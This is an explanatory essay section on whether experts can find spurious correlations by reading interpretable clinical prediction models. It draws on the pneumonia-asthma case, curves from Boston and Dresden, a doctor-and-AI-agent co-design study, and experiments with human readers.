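It is hard to judge how far an extreme event is from a model's training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Madrid, so a global model's training data may include many similar days. Likewise, if a flood network is trained on hundreds of rivers, its data may include similar floods elsewhere. Equations should be most useful in conditions that appear nowhere in the training data, but these are so rare that researchers have few real cases to test this on.

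## Whether experts can spot a spurious correlation by reading the model

Even if a readable model has learned a spurious correlation, a person may notice it and remove it before anyone uses the model. Doctors have found serious errors by reading small models, usually because an input moved the predicted risk in the wrong direction. People have done worse in experiments, although these mostly tested explanations of black boxes or mistakes in single predictions, not readable models that contained a spurious correlation.

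### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another system in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might send these patients home without that treatment.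 Like the link between antibiotics and sepsis, this correlation could hold in every hospital and fail only when staff acted on the prediction.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem by removing that input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but it worried more that the networks had learned similar patterns nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more intensive care, so a network might wrongly rate them as low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct the weight by hand.

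Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's data with a generalised additive model that also included a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted chance of death, each f_j is a curve for one input, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 inputs and ten pairs. The team trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its test AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

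This model also predicted a lower risk for asthmatic patients. The team already knew to look for that pattern, so finding it isn't a fair test of whether experts can spot a spurious correlation by reading the model. But the model also lowered the risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which no one had noticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, and they would edit both curves if further investigation confirmed it.

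Reading the curves also revealed a problem in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contained no values in that range. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, apparently because someone had coded every normal or unmeasured value that way.

### What editing the curve does to accuracy and safety

Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so the team can delete one without changing the average risk score. The team can also redraw the asthma curve so that asthma raises the risk. Either change can make the model look less accurate on past records, where asthmatic patients died less often.

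Suppose that 6% of past patients with asthma died after intensive care, but that 20% would have died at home. Other patients had a death rate of 11%, and the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%. If the patients with asthma are otherwise similar to the rest, three versions of the model give these results:

| Predicted risk with asthma | Brier score on past asthmatic patients | Decision | Expected deaths per 1,000 |
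|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (as learned) | 0.0564 | Home | 200 |
| 11% (asthma curve deleted) | 0.0589 | Hospital | 60 |
| 20% (asthma curve redrawn) | 0.0760 | Hospital | 60 |

The version that scores best on past data causes the most deaths in the table, which assumes that admitted patients still get intensive care. Past records can't show how high the redrawn curve should be, because hardly any asthmatic patients went without this care. The height has to come from medical judgement or other studies. Caruana and colleagues do not report accuracy after an edit, and nobody tested the edited model on patients, so the gain in safety is an untested argument.

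Whether the asthma curve is wrong depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting costs should keep it, because asthmatic patients will probably continue to receive good care. A reader therefore needs to know how people will use the model as well as what it has learned.

Caruana also advises against removing asthma from the data to fix the problem. If the team retrained the model without it, other inputs that identify many of the same patients, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect and make the fault harder to see. Keeping asthma in during training gives the pattern its own curve, which someone can then edit.

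### Albumin and oxygen in Boston and Dresden

In the Boston–Dresden study, where simpler models lost less accuracy between hospitals, Bohlen and colleagues also compared the curves that the same kind of model learned in each place. Heart rate had a similar relation to death in both, with the lowest risk at 70 to 80 beats per minute. So did carbon dioxide in the blood. Other curves differed, including these:

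| Input | Boston | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin, a blood protein | Higher level, lower risk | Higher level, higher risk |
| Share of oxygen in the air breathed in | Higher share, lower risk | Higher share, higher risk |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | Risk highest at very low values | Little relation to risk |
| Coma score (low means less responsive) | Lower score, higher risk | Same direction, but weaker |

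An expert in Dresden could probably spot the problem with the albumin curve without seeing any data from Boston, because medical research links low albumin to a higher risk of death and the curve shows the opposite. Finding the cause would take more work. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that something specific to the dataset distorted the relation, but they do not identify it. In Boston, the curve agreed with medical knowledge, so a reader there would have had no warning that the relation would reverse in Dresden.

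Roughly the opposite is true for oxygen. Doctors give more oxygen to patients whose lungs are failing, so they would expect risk to rise with the share of oxygen. The Dresden curve shows this and would look sound to them, but the Boston curve might surprise them. The curves probably differ because Dresden recorded 21%, the share in ordinary air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. The average recorded share was 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston, where the value was missing for 46% of patients.

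A doctor in Dresden who received the Boston model could still find the problem before using it. The lowest recorded values in Dresden belong to patients breathing ordinary air, who are often the least ill, and the Boston curve would raise their predicted risk. To see this, the doctor needs the model's curve and knowledge of how Dresden records these values, but not Boston's patient records. Bohlen and colleagues recommend this kind of check whenever a hospital imports a model.

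A problem with the coma score would be harder to catch, because the direction of its curve was right in both hospitals and few doctors could say from memory how steep it should be. Dresden recorded the minimum score more often, possibly because of how staff scored sedated patients, and this may have weakened the score's relation to the outcome. Even a careful reading of every curve would not have fully explained the complex models' larger losses.

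### Doctors and an AI agent revise a model together

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method in which experts review a model as it is developed. An AI agent based on a language model reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. It answers them for each patient and uses the answers in a logistic regression, keeping a new question if it improves the predictions. Doctors and data scientists then read the model, look at its mistakes and change the agent's instructions or data for the next round. Each review took one to two hours.

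The first model used only five questions to predict whether a child with a head injury would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. The data came from two children's emergency departments in California (Oakland and Mission Bay) and initially included 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without. The reviewers were an emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists.

| Round | AUROC | Fault | Change for the next round |
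|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Two questions reflected a known diagnosis or the style of the notes | Removed patients with earlier scan results and reworded the questions |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each effect to have the direction a language model expected |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC was 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 in Mission Bay | Gave the two departments equal weight |
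| 4 | 0.91 | – | – |

One of the faulty questions in the first round was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn this only from a scan, so the team checked the records and found that many children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. This is *data leakage*, in which the inputs contain information that would not be available when someone uses the model. Removing patients with earlier scan results left 304 children with a brain injury. The other faulty question was whether the note mentioned a coma score at all, which depends more on how the doctor wrote the note than on the child's condition.

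People found these shortcuts by reading the model. A black box could have used the same information, and its AUROC of 0.92 would have looked like success. Correcting the faults lowered the score, as it did with the asthma edit.

The team found the third fault by testing the model separately in each department. The strongest input was loss of consciousness, a well-known sign of brain injury whose effect had the expected direction. It separated the two groups of children well in Oakland but not in Mission Bay. Nobody could have seen this from the model's weights, because the model used the same weight for both departments. After the change, AUROC rose to 0.80 in Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 in Oakland. Both departments supplied training data and the team had already seen the results for each, so these figures aren't evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital.

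The remedy for the second fault may also fail, because requiring every effect to have the expected direction removes the visible sign of a problem without finding its cause. If a normal coma score raised the predicted risk because of some habit in how the notes were written, the same habit could still influence the model through a question whose effect has the expected direction.

The final model did better than PECARN, a widely used set of rules for deciding which children need a scan. PECARN's AUROC was 0.75 on the same notes. When Feng and colleagues set the final model to detect about 91% of brain injuries, it ruled out injury in 81% of the children without one, but the confidence interval runs from 55% to 88%.

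The second model predicted kidney injury after general surgery, using ten questions about notes written before the operation. The team developed it on 800 patients with kidney injury and 800 without, then tested it on patients from a later period.

| Round | AUROC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUROC, April to December 2024 | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | Ignored the type of surgery |
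| 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Questions too vague, no medications |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | – |

Here the reviewers mainly supplied missing knowledge, and their largest contribution was telling the agent to consider the surgery as well as the patient. An older kidney risk score had an AUROC of 0.67 in the later period, so the improvement over existing practice lasted at least those nine months. More precise questions improved performance in the first period but not in the second.

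The reviewers did not catch every problem by reading the models, even though the models were very short. In the first kidney model, a low proportion of red blood cells reduced the predicted risk, although doctors would expect anaemia to raise it. In the first brain injury model, having no seizures raised the predicted risk. Feng and colleagues list neither among the problems the reviewers raised in those rounds. Both inputs dropped out of the later models anyway.

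It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reviewers. Running the agent's search for longer did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that the reviewers' changes mattered. But only one team worked on each model, and the researchers who reviewed the models had also designed the method. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have found different problems.

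### Experiments with human readers

The cases above record faults that people found. To estimate how many they miss, researchers have to plant a fault and see who notices.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained neural networks on images after planting a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. They counted a network as relying on the planted feature if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They then tested three kinds of *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after training. Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the prediction, concept scores show how much the prediction depends on a named idea such as "tag", and the third kind lists the most influential training images.

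On X-rays of hands, the heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. Their similarity to a correct explanation, which marked only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. But heat maps of networks that did not use the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily suspect a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Even for the visible marks, a user had to choose an image that contained the mark or test for it by name, which only someone who already suspects the mark can do.

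Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate networks that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly chose who would be told about possible spurious signals. The participants then said how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Shortcut network, not told | Sound network, told | Shortcut network, told |
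|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been told what shortcut to look for somewhat more doubtful about the shortcut networks, but their median rating was still in the middle of the scale. The median fell below 3 only for people who knew what to look for and saw concept scores. Seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of the network without a shortcut as much as their ratings of the shortcut networks, so the images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them distinguish the networks.

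This supports Rudin's criticism of explaining black boxes after the fact, but it doesn't show that interpretable models are better, because the experiment didn't include one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to that comparison. Its preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, varied how many inputs a model used and whether people could see its workings.

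People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing the workings also made them *less* able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think happened because the extra information overloaded them. This is a serious objection to the idea that transparency automatically helps people find faults. But the participants were judging individual predictions, and a doctor who reviews every curve before a hospital adopts a model has a different task and more time.

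Clinicians have also had trouble with faulty models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which clinicians judged, from descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The clinicians came from 13 American states and included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

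Standard predictions with image-based explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. When the researchers made the AI systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the harm, according to a 2023 summary by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. But the explanations again described a black box, and the clinicians were diagnosing a patient rather than inspecting the model.

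More recent studies also examine how doctors use advice about a patient. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2025), doctors received safe and unsafe treatment recommendations for six simulated patients with sepsis. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) included ten cases in which clinicians saw an insulin dose with a deliberately scrambled explanation and no warning. Such tests can measure whether doctors rely too heavily on explanations. To test Rudin's claim, researchers would need to give experts complete models, some with a planted shortcut, and also count how many sound curves the experts wrongly removed.

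### When reading is likely to work

Reading a model works best when it has few inputs. An expert can examine all 56 curves and heat maps in the pneumonia model in one sitting. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Its AUROC of 0.783 was almost the same as that of boosted trees. They showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. One patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year, which reasonably explains a high predicted risk. But a fault in a curve that affected none of the three patients would not have appeared.

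The reader also needs to know what to expect. Asthma stood out because doctors already considered it dangerous in pneumonia. By contrast, when the model's risk curve for age jumped slightly at 67, Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the jump was real, though they suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity or insurance. An input can also look suspicious because it has no obvious connection with the body. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model of death in intensive care for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Anyone who saw this input would realise the prediction could fail if visiting customs changed.

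A shortcut that agrees with expectations is much easier to miss. The pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with no blood urea measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. This pattern makes sense to a reader, but it depends on the hospital's testing policy. If the hospital began testing everyone, a missing value would no longer identify healthy patients.

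Finally, experts can spot the fault only if it is visible in one part of the model. Suppose ten inputs each weakly indicate which hospital a patient attended, and each adds 0.1 to the predicted log odds of death as a result. No single curve would look wrong, but together the ten effects would multiply the predicted odds by about 2.7. Concept scores that leak information can hide a shortcut in the same way.
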